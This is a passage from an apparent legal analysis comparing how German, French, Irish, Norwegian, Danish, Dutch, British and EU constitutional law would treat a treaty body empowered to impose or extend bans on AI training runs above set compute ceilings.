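The usual test is whether an institution has exceeded its powers in a manifest and structurally significant way. The Court developed this test for the EU because an organisation has only the powers parliament approved, and that reason should hold for an AI body too. If the technical body ordered a pause in a kind of research that the treaty clearly did not cover, German authorities might be forbidden to enforce the order while other members insisted that it was valid. A treaty with its own procedure for challenging such orders would reduce the risk, though the bond case shows that German judges do not always accept the result of such a procedure.

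### The Canada trade agreement

The closest German precedent for an AI council concerns the Joint Committee created by the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between Canada and the EU and its member states. The committee consists of Canadian and EU representatives, and its decisions bind both sides, subject to any internal procedures they need to complete. It can issue interpretations that bind the agreement's tribunals, add new kinds of intellectual property, and amend most of the protocols and annexes, which make up the bulk of the text.

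Germany has no seat on the committee. Canada and the EU must agree on each decision, but the EU's members normally settle their common position by a qualified majority. Germany could therefore be outvoted within the EU and have to accept the committee's decision. It was also unclear whether changes to the annexes needed the parties' approval, because the agreement provides only that the parties "may approve" them.

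More than 190,000 people joined the constitutional complaints, and Die Linke's parliamentary group also sued. In October 2016 they asked the judges to stop the government from agreeing to apply CETA provisionally, before all the national parliaments had ratified it.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused an injunction after weighing the harm of stopping a lawful agreement against the harm of letting an unlawful one begin. An injunction could have ended the agreement altogether and damaged Europe's reliability as a negotiating partner. Letting the agreement begin carried constitutional risks, but the government could control them with safeguards.

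The Court could not rule out that the committee system affected the democratic core that Article 79(3) protects. If German officials have no influence on a committee, voters cannot hold anyone in Germany responsible for its decisions. The Court thought democratic legitimacy would probably be secure only if Germany had to approve decisions affecting national powers or the scope of the EU's programme.

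It therefore made the refusal depend on three safeguards:

- Provisional application would cover only matters that undoubtedly belonged to the EU, which left out investment protection and its tribunals, among other things.
- The committee's decisions would need enough democratic backing. The judges suggested that the EU's members could agree unanimously on their position before the committee amended an annex.
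- Germany had to be able to end provisional application as a last resort. The agreement did not clearly give a single member state this right, so the government had to declare to the other parties that it understood the text that way.

The Bundestag had already told the government in September 2016 to keep it informed and to secure exceptions for matters within national powers (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021). The EU's members then attached a series of statements to their decision of 28 October 2016. Under one, the EU's position in the Joint Committee would need "common accord", which gave Germany a veto. In another, the European Commission promised not to propose amendments or binding interpretations before the German Court's final ruling.

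In its final ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected the complaints and Die Linke's claim. It still doubted that the committee would have enough democratic legitimacy under the agreement as written, but it did not have to decide this because the statements had removed the danger during provisional application. If the committee overstepped later, German institutions would have to oppose it, and the government could give notice as a last resort.

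The Court relied on the consent of Germany's representative in Brussels as a safeguard for the provisional period. The consumer organisation foodwatch was one of the groups behind the complaints. Its *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022) somewhat overstates the safeguard by saying that the committee could not decide without the German government and the Bundestag. The Bundestag approved CETA in December 2022, but the judges have not said whether the committee would be constitutional without the veto once the agreement is fully in force.

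CETA expressly gives private people no rights or duties in domestic courts. In the United States, a clause like that in an AI treaty would answer most of the objection to a treaty body. The German judges still worried about who controlled CETA's committee, because its decisions would bind Germany and parliament would be under pressure to carry them out.

### Two definitions of a transfer

Eight months after the CETA order, the Federal Constitutional Court defined a transfer of sovereign powers in a way that seems to conflict with the missile judgment. The case, *Act of approval to ESM amendments* (2022), concerned the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to euro countries in financial trouble. Six members of the Bundestag complained that reforms to the fund had changed the EU's programme without the proper procedure.

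The Court dismissed their complaint as inadmissible because they had not shown that the reforms might transfer sovereign powers. According to the decision's headnote, a transfer occurs when an institution may take measures "with direct consequences for those subject to the law in Germany". The fund lends money to states on conditions, which may require a borrowing state to cut pensions or change its labour law. Because the state's own parliament or government has to make those changes, the fund itself does not exercise sovereign powers over anyone.

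In 1984, by contrast, the Court had found a transfer even though NATO could not give orders to individuals. The later judges cited that missile case. They wrote that a transfer "ordinarily" involves direct legal consequences, but left open whether serious practical effects could be enough. They also listed arguments for a wider definition. For example, German law can treat an official warning about a product or a group as an interference with fundamental rights, even though the warning orders nobody to do anything.

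The 2022 order does not overrule the 1984 judgment. The two can be reconciled fairly naturally if a transfer occurs when an outside body can produce the result by itself, whether through a legal order or a physical act. An American President could have launched a missile from German soil without any German official acting, whereas a lender's conditions have no effect in a borrowing country until that country acts. Neither ruling states the test in quite these terms, and the Court may yet choose a broader one.

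This is consistent with earlier cases, in which the Court found that sovereign powers had been transferred to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which controlled flights and charged airlines fees. The 2022 order also suggested that the ESM might have exercised sovereign powers when it could give money directly to banks and agree conditions with them, a power the reform was about to abolish.

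### An AI council that binds only the state

If the council lowered the training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and Germany then had to change its own law, the situation would resemble the ESM's conditions more than the missile case. The council would probably not have received sovereign powers in the 2022 sense, so Article 59(2) would apply and an ordinary statute would be enough to approve the treaty.

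If a court preferred the wider 1984 definition, Article 24(1) would apply instead. That article also requires only a statute, so outside the EU the choice of definition would not change the number of votes needed, but it would affect how specifically parliament had to describe the council's powers.

Within the EU's sphere, more would depend on it. To decide whether an institution belongs there, the Court looks at the whole arrangement, including whether EU bodies take part, whether only EU members may join, and whether the subject is one the EU already handles. A worldwide treaty led by the United States and China would most likely fall outside, even though the EU regulates AI. It would be a closer case if European governments created their own monitoring agency and used the European Commission to run it. (Whether the EU itself could join is a separate matter.)

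The government might prefer to rely on Article 24(2) by calling the treaty a collective security system. The two AI drafts aim partly to protect states from one another, and they allow military action against a state that defects. But they contain no mutual promise of defence, and most of their rules concern research by civilians. The argument would bring little advantage anyway, because Parliament would still have to approve the treaty by statute, although the government could then point to the freedom the Court gave it over NATO in 2001.

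CETA suggests that the main problem would be Germany's lack of influence. Under the Scher draft, Germany would start without a seat on the Executive Council, so it would have no vote on a new ceiling or an amendment. In 1984 the Court accepted a right to be consulted as enough, but it tied that to the special position of a nuclear power in the alliance. It expressly left open whether Germany could accept a body in which it had no influence at all, or one that treated it worse than similar states, and the Scher draft comes close to doing both.

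The If Anyone Builds It draft gives Germany one vote in the Conference of the Parties and a chance of election to the Executive Council. Other states could still outvote Germany, but the Court has accepted majority voting in the EU for decades. This draft is therefore probably easier to defend in Germany than the Scher draft, though the Scher draft is easier to defend in the United States because it gives that country a veto.

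The judges in 2016 were reassured that Germany could end its provisional application of CETA at short notice and return to its earlier trade rules. Leaving either draft AI treaty would be far slower and more expensive. German negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for a vote on changes that affect German companies, or for a right to refuse a new ceiling until the Bundestag had approved it.

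### An AI body that gives orders to companies

Germany would clearly have transferred sovereign powers if the technical body could order a laboratory in Munich to stop a training run and the order were binding without any German decision. The same would be true if an inspector could make a run unlawful by refusing to approve it. Article 24(1) would allow such a transfer in principle, whereas several scholars think no statute or treaty could authorize one in the United States.

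Parliament would need an ordinary majority if the body stood outside the EU's programme, and two-thirds if it was closely tied to the EU and changed the Basic Law in substance. The patent case makes a two-thirds requirement likely if the body took over work from German courts. A cautious government might seek two-thirds anyway, because approval by too small a majority would be invalid, along with everything that depended on it.

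A two-thirds majority could be hard to reach in the Bundestag elected in February 2025, where it means 420 of 630 members. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats won 328 seats between them, and the Greens won 85, so the three together would be seven votes short. They would need help from Die Linke or the far-right AfD.

Article 79(3) would apply whatever majority approved the transfer. A power to halt one narrow kind of computing, for a stated reason, would leave the Bundestag with nearly all its usual work, so it probably would not empty German democracy of substance. An unlimited power over AI would be more doubtful, because so much of the economy may come to depend on AI. Companies would also need adequate legal protection against the body's orders, which a separate line of German cases addresses.

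### What the approving statute would have to describe

Under the 2022 order, parliament may transfer particular powers but not sovereign authority as such, and it must specify the content and scope of those powers. The details may be in the treaty itself, which parliament approves together with the statute. The missile judgment allows open wording where a subject changes quickly. Relying on that judgment for orders to private companies would be risky, since the Court also considers what interests the requirement to be specific protects.

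The treaty needs the least detail about *keeping* the halt if it sets the ceiling itself. If an inspector or technical body decides case by case whether a training run may go ahead, the treaty should state what the decision-maker must examine and on what grounds it may refuse.

For an extension, the treaty would need a required finding and a maximum period, much as in the United States. If Germany had a vote, the Bundestag could also forbid the German delegate to vote for an extension without a new statute, as it did for some of the Lisbon Treaty's shortcuts.

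*Tightening* the rules needs the most care. A treaty might allow the council to lower the ceiling to no less than 10^22 FLOP, and only as far as needed to keep a stated capability out of reach. A change within those limits would carry out a programme that the Bundestag had approved. A ban on a new field of research might be the kind of fundamental change that requires another statute. The ESM reform offers a model for such changes. The ESM's governors may rewrite the criteria for certain loans, but the new text takes effect only after each member has completed its national procedures. This process is safe but slow, so it could hardly apply to the Director-General's thirty-day emergency orders. The original treaty would need to set limits on those orders.

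The text should also state when the body may lift the halt. Raising the ceiling after the body finds that certain safety conditions are met would fit the programme parliament approved, but removing the ban because the council's members had changed their minds might not. The government has more freedom in lifting a halt than in taking on new duties, since under the 1984 judgment it can terminate a treaty without a statute. As in the United States, though, a ceiling written into an ordinary statute would stay in force until parliament repealed it.

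## Referendums, special majorities and constitutional amendment in other European states

Several other European constitutions let the state give binding powers to a treaty body, but often only through a more demanding procedure than an ordinary statute needs. France may first have to amend its constitution, Ireland may have to hold a referendum, and Norway and Denmark may need very large parliamentary majorities. Norway and Denmark mostly reserve this requirement for bodies that can give orders to people or companies, whereas France and Ireland have sometimes applied theirs to treaties that bound only the state.

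To compare them, suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP for five years and lets the treaty body extend the ban by majority vote. In the fifth year, the body adds two more years over one country's objection. The constitutional problem for that country would arise at ratification, when it has to decide whether it may accept a voting rule that could have this result.

### France

France has more at stake than most of Europe because Mistral AI, which develops large models, is based in Paris. By outside estimates, Mistral has already trained models using well over 10^24 FLOP.

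Before France ratifies a treaty, the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either house or sixty members of either house may ask the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, whether the treaty conflicts with the Constitution. If the court finds a conflict, Article 54 forbids ratification until France has amended the Constitution. Both houses must pass the amendment in the same words. It then goes to a referendum or, if the President prefers, to a joint sitting of parliament, where it needs three-fifths of the votes cast. The Senate can therefore block an amendment, although the government can usually pass an ordinary statute without the Senate's consent.

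The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999* lists three reasons why a treaty may require a constitutional amendment. The treaty may contradict a clause of the Constitution, endanger constitutional rights and freedoms, or undermine the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty". A long ban on training might raise a rights issue, since French law protects freedom of enterprise. But parliament may restrict that freedom for good public reasons, so sovereignty is the more serious obstacle.

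The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 92-308 DC of 9 April 1992* (1992), on the Maastricht Treaty, gives the fullest account of that test. The 1946 constitution's preamble, which is still in force, accepts limits on sovereignty that are necessary for peace, provided other states accept them too. The judges concluded that France may join a permanent organisation and transfer decision-making powers to it. But they found that Maastricht required a constitutional amendment on three points: voting by other Europeans in French municipal elections, the single currency, and visas.

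The visa rules are the closest match to a vote on an AI halt. European ministers were at first to decide unanimously which foreigners needed a visa. In an emergency they could impose a visa requirement by qualified majority for up to six months, but extending it required the normal procedure. From 1996 the normal procedure would also change to qualified majority. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the unanimous decisions and the temporary emergency measures. It rejected the change planned for 1996, even though the treaty left each state responsible for public order and internal security.

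By that reasoning, France could probably accept the Director-General's thirty-day power to tighten an AI halt, as long as any longer measure needed French consent. A two-year extension by majority vote looks much more like the 1996 rule. France could be outvoted under the If Anyone Builds It draft, and under the Scher draft it would initially have no vote.

This assumes that AI training is an essential matter, like borders and money. France had accepted majority voting on trade and farming for years without an amendment, and the judges never defined "essential" in general terms. A government that wanted to avoid an amendment could describe the halt as industrial regulation of one narrow activity. But the halt would also stop the French state from training models for its own armed forces, and its drafters justify it as a matter of survival. That would make it hard to argue that France was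 giving up something minor, so an amendment would probably be needed.

The second leading case concerned the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In *98-408 DC* (1999), the Conseil constitutionnel found that the ICC's treaty conflicted with the immunities of the French President, ministers and members of parliament. It also objected that France might have to surrender someone whom a French amnesty or time limit protected. But it allowed the ICC to take over a case if France was shielding a suspect, because the treaty listed exhaustively and objectively the circumstances in which this could happen. An AI treaty would benefit from the same kind of drafting, such as allowing an extension only after specified test results.

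Inspections could also raise a constitutional problem. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor could sometimes interview witnesses and visit public places in France without French officials present. The Conseil constitutionnel held that, without special circumstances, this was liable to violate national sovereignty even if the prosecutor used no force. It did not object to requests that French authorities would carry out under French procedures. If American and Chinese inspectors entered a data centre near Paris, a French official should therefore accompany them. The inspectors' power to refuse permission for a training run would remain a constitutional problem even with an official present.

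A 2005 ruling shows that the test can apply to a treaty that gives no outside body power over anyone in France. The Conseil considered two treaties abolishing the death penalty. One had no withdrawal clause, and the judges held that France could not bind itself irrevocably in a field inherent to national sovereignty without amending the Constitution. The other allowed withdrawal and needed no amendment. France amended the Constitution in 2007. Both AI drafts allow withdrawal, so the ruling does not directly require an amendment for them, but a challenger could point to how difficult they make withdrawal.

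France has amended its Constitution quickly when the political will existed. Parliament changed it in June 1992, less than three months after the Conseil constitutionnel's first Maastricht decision. The same amendment let groups of members of parliament refer treaties to the Conseil, whose second decision records that senators immediately used this right to send Maastricht back. The Conseil found no remaining conflict with the Constitution, and voters approved ratification that September with 51 per cent of the vote. In July 1999, France added a single sentence to the Constitution allowing the Republic to recognise the International Criminal Court under the treaty signed the year before.

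A similar sentence could authorise an AI treaty, including majority votes on extensions. If it referred only to the treaty as signed, a later change to the treaty could need another constitutional amendment. France could go further than Germany by amending its Constitution, because the French text prohibits amending only the republican form of government, and the Conseil has refused since 2003 to review constitutional amendments.

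### Ireland

In Ireland the government conducts foreign relations, and a treaty has no domestic effect until parliament enacts it. The Dáil, the lower house, must approve a treaty that costs public money. The Supreme Court ruled in *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987) that a treaty body can raise a constitutional problem even if it binds only the state.

Raymond Crotty, an economist, challenged the Single European Act, a treaty that reformed the European Communities. Part of it committed member states to cooperate on foreign policy. Although that part contained no orders to anyone in Ireland, a majority of the Supreme Court judges held that it would unconstitutionally restrict the government's freedom to make foreign policy. Doyle (2023) explains in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that the dissenters thought the commitments were too vague to restrict anyone. In a referendum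 in May 1987, voters approved the amendment that allowed ratification. An Irish amendment needs the approval of both houses of parliament and then a simple majority of the votes cast.

Read literally, *Crotty* could forbid most treaties, since nearly all restrict a government's later choices. In *Pringle v. Government of Ireland* (2012), a challenge to the European Stability Mechanism, the Supreme Court read it more narrowly. According to Doyle, the majority held that the constitutional limit applies to handing policy-making to an international organisation, and that a state may still accept ordinary treaty obligations.

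An AI ban with a fixed length would pass that test fairly easily, because Ireland would have chosen the policy itself. A body that decides every few years whether the ban should continue would be making policy for Ireland, so our hypothetical extension power would probably need a referendum. Negotiators could reduce the risk of needing one by writing the policy into the treaty. For example, the ban might continue until a named safety test had been passed, and the body would judge only whether that had happened.

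The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Costello v. Government of Ireland* (2022). Patrick Costello, a Green member of the Dáil, challenged the ratification of CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which the German court had already considered. He objected to its tribunals, which let foreign investors claim compensation from a state. Irish courts would have had to enforce the tribunals' awards almost automatically. The Court held by four votes to three that Ireland could not ratify CETA as Irish law then stood. The French Conseil constitutionnel had decided in 2017 that CETA required no constitutional amendment, partly because the tribunals could award money but could not annul French measures.

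*Costello* is a weak precedent because all seven judges wrote separately, and Doyle concludes that no single reason for finding CETA unconstitutional had majority support. Justice Gerard Hogan's opinion still bears directly on an AI council. In Hogan (2022), his opinion in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, he called the binding interpretations of CETA's Joint Committee "quasi-legislation". He thought they could amend the agreement in practice and cost public money without the Dáil's prior consent. This was his own view, not the Court's ruling. He also thought CETA would compromise parliament's legislative power, but John Cotter, a law lecturer at Keele University, counts five judges who disagreed.

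The Court also accepted, by six votes to one, Hogan's remedy for solving the problem without a referendum. Parliament could amend the Arbitration Act so that the High Court could refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its obligations under European Union law. The deputy prime minister, Leo Varadkar, responded that the government was still committed to full ratification, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CETA ratification challenge accepted by Supreme Court* (2022). In 2025 the government published the outline of a bill to amend the Act.

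Parliament could give the High Court a similar power over a treaty body's orders to AI companies. That would answer the complaint about automatic enforcement, but perhaps not the objection from *Crotty* if the body also made policy. Other states might reasonably worry that an Irish judge could let a training run continue.

### Norway

Norway's parliament, the Storting, consents to important treaties by simple majority under Article 26 of the constitution. Under Article 115, it can let an international organisation exercise powers that normally belong to Norwegian authorities, but only in specified fields. This requires three-quarters of the votes, with at least two-thirds of members present. If all 169 members vote, 43 can block the transfer of powers.

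The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023) distinguishes decisions that are binding *on* Norway from those that are binding *in* Norway. The first kind creates obligations between states, and consent by simple majority is normally enough. Decisions binding *in* Norway impose duties on people or companies without a further Norwegian decision, and may require the Article 115 procedure. The Court cautioned that the government's power to accept obligations by simple majority is "hardly unlimited", even when they bind only the state.

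The Storting may also approve transfers "of limited significance" by simple majority. The Constitution does not mention this exception, but it has become the normal route. Norway takes part in the European Union's single market although it is not an EU member, and the Storting has used the exception 22 times in connection with the market. It has used Article 115 only twice, for joining the market in 1992 and for European financial supervision in 2016.

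The 2023 case tested the exception on a package of energy rules. The EU agency ACER drafts decisions about electricity cables between countries. A separate European authority adopts them for Norway and sends them to the Norwegian energy regulator, which must order Statnett, the state company that runs the grid, to carry them out. The same authority can also demand information directly from energy companies and fine those that refuse. In 2018 the Storting voted 72 to 24 against using the three-quarters procedure, then approved the package by simple majority. The campaign group No to the EU sued.

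The foreign decisions formally bound only the regulator, a Norwegian public office, but the government could not instruct it, so ministers could not stop a decision from reaching Statnett. The parties and the Supreme Court of Norway agreed that this was a transfer of powers. Norway would therefore not avoid the problem by routing an AI council's orders through a regulator that had to obey the council and could ignore the minister.

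The transfer was still small enough for a simple majority, and the Court's summary, *The ACER case* (2023), records that the Storting acted constitutionally. The decisions concerned individual cases in a limited technical area. No to the EU argued that they would raise Norwegian electricity prices, but the judges thought any effect would be marginal compared with the effect of the cables and the common market. They also considered whether Norway takes part on equal terms, how much discretion the foreign body has, which social and political interests its decisions affect, and whether Norwegian authorities can correct bad results.

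A power to extend a ban on training large models at a Norwegian data centre by two years would fare worse on most of these points. The subject is narrow, but the body would be making a broad judgement about risk, and Norway could do nothing about the result if other states outvoted it. If the extension bound companies directly, the three-quarters procedure would be the safe choice. If it only obliged Norway to extend its own ban, a simple majority would probably be enough.

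In the same case, the Supreme Court of Norway held that the Storting has no general duty to consider a new transfer together with earlier ones in the same field, though it did not rule out exceptions. A government could therefore ask for consent first to inspections, a few years later to binding pauses, and later still to extensions. Each transfer might look minor even if the combined transfer did not.

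### Denmark

Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets parliament delegate powers to international authorities "to such extent as shall be provided by statute". The statute needs the votes of five-sixths of all members, or 150 of 179. If it wins only an ordinary majority, the government may put it to a referendum. Voters can then reject it by a majority vote, provided that at least 30 per cent of the electorate votes against it.

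On the established reading, section 20 covers only powers that an outside body can exercise directly over people or companies in Denmark. For other important treaties, section 19 requires parliament's consent by ordinary majority. The Unified Patent Court fell under section 20 because its judgments would bind Danish companies. The government could not get a five-sixths majority in parliament, so it held a referendum in May 2014, and about 62 per cent voted in favour. Denmark approved the EU's Lisbon Treaty by ordinary majority, and the Danish Supreme Court upheld this in 2013.

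In the leading case, *Carlsen v. Rasmussen* (1998), a group of citizens challenged Denmark's membership of the European Union under the Maastricht Treaty. They argued that the transferred powers were too vague, especially a clause that let the Community act where the treaty gave it no specific power. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, but it read the words about extent to mean that Parliament may describe the powers in broad categories but may not leave the organisation to determine their limits. Danish courts may also refuse to apply a measure that goes beyond what Denmark transferred.

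If the treaty body could prolong only the duty Denmark owes to other states, the treaty would need an ordinary majority. If the extension bound Danish laboratories directly, the treaty would need 150 votes or a referendum, and the statute would have to describe the power. A power "to extend the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP by up to two years" should be specific enough. A power to change which research is forbidden would be harder to reconcile with the 1998 ruling, much as it would be in Germany.

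### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution is the most open of the five. Article 92 allows a treaty to give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions, and an ordinary majority in each house can usually approve it. If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, Article 91(3) requires two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. Parliament can therefore accept a conflicting treaty without amending the constitution.

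A treaty does not need a two-thirds majority in the Dutch parliament merely because it gives an international body power over people. Under Article 93, the body's decisions can bind a Dutch company directly even if parliament approved the treaty by ordinary majority. The treaty might conflict with the constitution, and so need two-thirds, if the body could seize chips without the compensation that Article 14 requires or punish researchers for offences that no statute had defined. A power to extend an existing ban would probably involve neither, so an ordinary majority should be enough to approve the treaty, even if the Dutch government later voted against an extension.

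Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether statutes and treaties comply with it, so there is no leading court case. Parliament decides whether a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, after advice from the Council of State. It used the two-thirds procedure to approve the statute of the International Criminal Court, chiefly because the statute did not respect the monarch's immunity. France had needed a constitutional amendment for much the same problem. The Dutch system gives a treaty's opponents less protection, since an ordinary majority can decide that the special majority is unnecessary and nobody can challenge that decision in court.

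### The five systems compared

The last column applies each test to a treaty that lets a majority extend a training ban over the country's objection.

| Country | Provision and leading cases | Test | Harder procedure | Can a body that binds only the state trigger it? | Power to extend the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Article 54; Maastricht (1992), International Criminal Court (1999) | Does the treaty undermine the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty? | Amendment by both houses, then a referendum or three-fifths in a joint sitting | Yes | Amendment likely, except for short emergency measures |
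| Ireland | Articles 5 and 29; *Crotty* (1987), *Costello* (2022) | Does the treaty hand policy-making to an international body? | Amendment by both houses and a referendum | Yes, if it makes policy | Referendum likely unless the treaty fixes the conditions for extension |
| Norway | Articles 26 and 115; energy regulator case (2023) | Are decisions binding in Norway, and is the transfer more than minor? | Three-quarters of votes, with two-thirds of members present | Generally no, unless it can command an independent regulator | Simple majority if it binds only the state; probably three-quarters if it binds companies |
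| Denmark | Section 20; *Carlsen v. Rasmussen* (1998) | Can the body exercise specified powers directly over people in Denmark? | Five-sixths of members, or a referendum | No | Ordinary majority if it binds only the state; otherwise five-sixths or a referendum |
| Netherlands | Articles 91(3) and 92; no leading case | Does the treaty conflict with the constitution? | Two-thirds of votes cast in each house | Yes, but only if there is a conflict | Ordinary majority, unless the power conflicts with a constitutional right |

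## The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Unlike the countries in the last section, the United Kingdom has no written constitution that stands above ordinary statutes, so Parliament can authorise almost any international delegation by statute and cancel it the same way. The European Union is harder to assess, because the Union and its members share the power to make treaties and it isn't obvious whether the Union, its members or both would sign one on AI. In China, the body that ratifies treaties also judges whether they comply with the constitution.

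### What the British Parliament can stop

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without statute. They can sign a treaty without a vote, but before they ratify it, the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires them to lay it before Parliament for 21 days on which both Houses sit. If neither House objects, they may ratify it.

If the House of Lords alone objects to a treaty, the minister only has to explain why the government still wants to ratify it. In January 2024 the Lords voted to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. If the House of Commons objects, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons may then object again, so it could in principle block a treaty forever, though a government usually has a majority there and controls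 most of the timetable. In exceptional cases, ministers may skip the whole procedure as long as neither House has already objected. A government that wanted to start an AI halt quickly might well claim that exception.

Parliament has much less control once a treaty body starts taking decisions. Section 25 of the Act excludes decisions made under a treaty from its definition of "treaty", unless they amend or replace the treaty. A council decision to lower a training ceiling stated in the treaty would arguably be an amendment. But the Act only restricts ratification, which it defines as depositing a formal instrument or notifying other parties that domestic procedures are complete. A ceiling that changed automatically would need neither step, so ministers would have nothing to lay before Parliament.

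Parliament closed a similar gap in 2008, when it barred ministers from supporting certain EU decisions until both Houses had approved them, much as German law restricts the German representative in Brussels. It could restrict a British delegate to an AI council in the same way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, this would have no effect, at least initially, because Britain would have no seat on the Executive Council.

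### *Miller* and the transfer of lawmaking power

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017) gives the standard modern explanation of why a ratified treaty has no domestic effect until Parliament passes a statute. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, ministers intended to use the prerogative to give formal notice of withdrawal. Gina Miller argued that they needed a statute, and the Court agreed by eight votes to three.

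The majority reasoned that ministers may make treaties without Parliament only because treaties create no rights or duties in domestic law. If treaties did, ministers could change the law by signing one. The majority therefore saw the separation of treaties from domestic law as a protection for Parliament.

EU membership was different because the European Communities Act 1972 gave legal force to rights and restrictions "from time to time created or arising by or under the Treaties". European institutions could adopt a regulation by majority vote, against British opposition, and it would bind people in Britain without a further British decision. The majority adopted a description of the Act as a "conduit pipe" for European law. They rejected a comparison with ministerial regulations because the European institutions did not act as Parliament's agents. In their view, Parliament had transferred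 part of its lawmaking power for as long as it wanted. Withdrawal would remove a source of British law, along with rights that people already held, so ministers could not bring it about alone. Lord Reed, dissenting, thought the Act gave effect to whatever European obligations the country had at the time, including none.

The 1972 Act is a precedent for an AI treaty. For almost half a century, Parliament let an outside body make rules for private people, which some American scholars think the US Constitution never allows Congress to do. A similar statute could make every new training ceiling binding on British laboratories, including London-based Google DeepMind, as soon as the treaty's council adopted it. British courts could interpret such a statute narrowly, but they couldn't strike it down for giving away too much power.

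Parliament could also take the power back, as it did when it repealed the 1972 Act. It cannot prevent a later Parliament from undoing a transfer or a safeguard. In 2011 it required a referendum before ministers could agree to treaty changes that gave the EU more powers, but a later Parliament repealed the requirement. The Irish parliament, by contrast, cannot remove the need for a referendum by statute. Repealing an AI statute would free British companies to train, but the UK would still have its treaty obligation to the other parties.

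*Miller* might make leaving slower, because ministers would probably need a new statute before giving notice of withdrawal if the AI statute closely followed the 1972 Act. This is less certain for a narrower statute, because the majority stressed how unusual the 1972 Act was. But ministers cannot use the prerogative to defeat the purpose of any statute. The UK Supreme Court cited a 1977 case in which ministers could not cancel an airline's status under an aviation treaty, because that would have made its statutory licence useless.

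### A British enabling statute

The *United Nations Act 1946* is a much shorter model. When the Security Council calls on the United Kingdom to apply measures short of armed force, the government may use an Order in Council to make whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient" to apply them. An Order in Council is legislation that ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. The order may create offences and provide for arrest, trial and punishment. Ministers must then lay it before Parliament, but the Act does not require a vote.

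The British government can implement United Nations measures by order very quickly. It made *The Terrorism (United Nations Measures) Order 2006* on 10 October, laid it before Parliament on 11 October and brought it into force the next day. The Supreme Court quashed the order in *Ahmed* in 2010. New Zealand's *United Nations Act 1946* goes further than the British Act of the same name, because a regulation made under it remains valid even if it conflicts with another Act.

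If the Security Council ordered an AI halt under Article 41 of the UN Charter, British ministers could probably use the 1946 Act straight away. They couldn't use it for decisions by a council created by a separate treaty. Parliament would have to pass a new statute for those, and it would have good reason to set tighter limits on ministers' powers, since the 1946 Act's words "necessary or expedient" give almost no guidance on how far ministers may go.

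A reasonable Act would state the original ceiling and the penalty for exceeding it, and could let a minister adopt a lower ceiling set by the council, down to a stated minimum. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers often made urgent public health rules that took effect at once but lapsed unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting recesses. The same procedure would suit the Director-General's thirty-day emergency orders under the AI drafts.

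Parliament could instead make it an offence to exceed "the ceiling in force under the treaty". A minister's vote at the council might then alter what British companies may do without formally changing the law. *Miller* gives an example from the 1960s, when the government extended British territorial waters and so made broadcasts from some ships criminal. The offence already existed, and the government had only changed the facts to which it applied. A court might be less comfortable with this reasoning if foreign governments changed the ceiling without a British vote, but a clear statute should be enough.

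### Who would sign for the European Union

The European Union can make treaties in its own name. In some areas its power is exclusive, so its members may not join a treaty separately unless the Union authorises them. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the power exclusive when a treaty "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has held that this condition is met if Union law already covers the treaty's area to a large extent, even if the two do not match exactly.

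If the Union alone may join an AI treaty, member governments in the Council of the European Union can approve it by qualified majority once the European Parliament consents. France would not ratify the treaty and Ireland would not hold a referendum on it, so most of the national procedures in the previous section would not apply. If the Union shares this power with its members, the Union and all its members would normally join, and each member would follow its own constitution.

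The Union used the exclusive route for its first AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, had drafted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Union signed in September 2024. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Member governments then approved it in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). They concluded that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, and that only the Union should become a party.

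The member governments were more concerned about who would speak in the convention's treaty body, the Conference of the Parties. The Union will ask for 27 votes, one for each member. If it doesn't get them, the Commission, the Union's executive, should propose letting the members join the convention as well. Each member may send a representative with the Commission's delegation, and the Commission should take no position there on national security. The governments also insisted that every later AI treaty require a new assessment of who has the power to sign it, so the convention does not settle who would sign a treaty halting AI training.

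The overlap would be weaker for a halt. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) supported exclusive power partly on the ground that the convention and the AI Act exclude much the same things, including research and development, national security and military uses. A halt would apply to all of these. The AI Act generally does not regulate research and testing before a product reaches the market, whereas a halt is meant to stop a model from being trained at all.

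The Commission would still have a respectable argument. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will pass that figure. A worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP would leave those rules with almost no new models to govern, and so would seem to affect common rules. On military training, however, the argument conflicts with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

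The most likely result is therefore a treaty that both the Union and its member states join, and a careful text would also need to allow for this. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives votes only to states, so negotiators would have to decide whether the Union could cast its members' votes.

### The Union's limits on delegation

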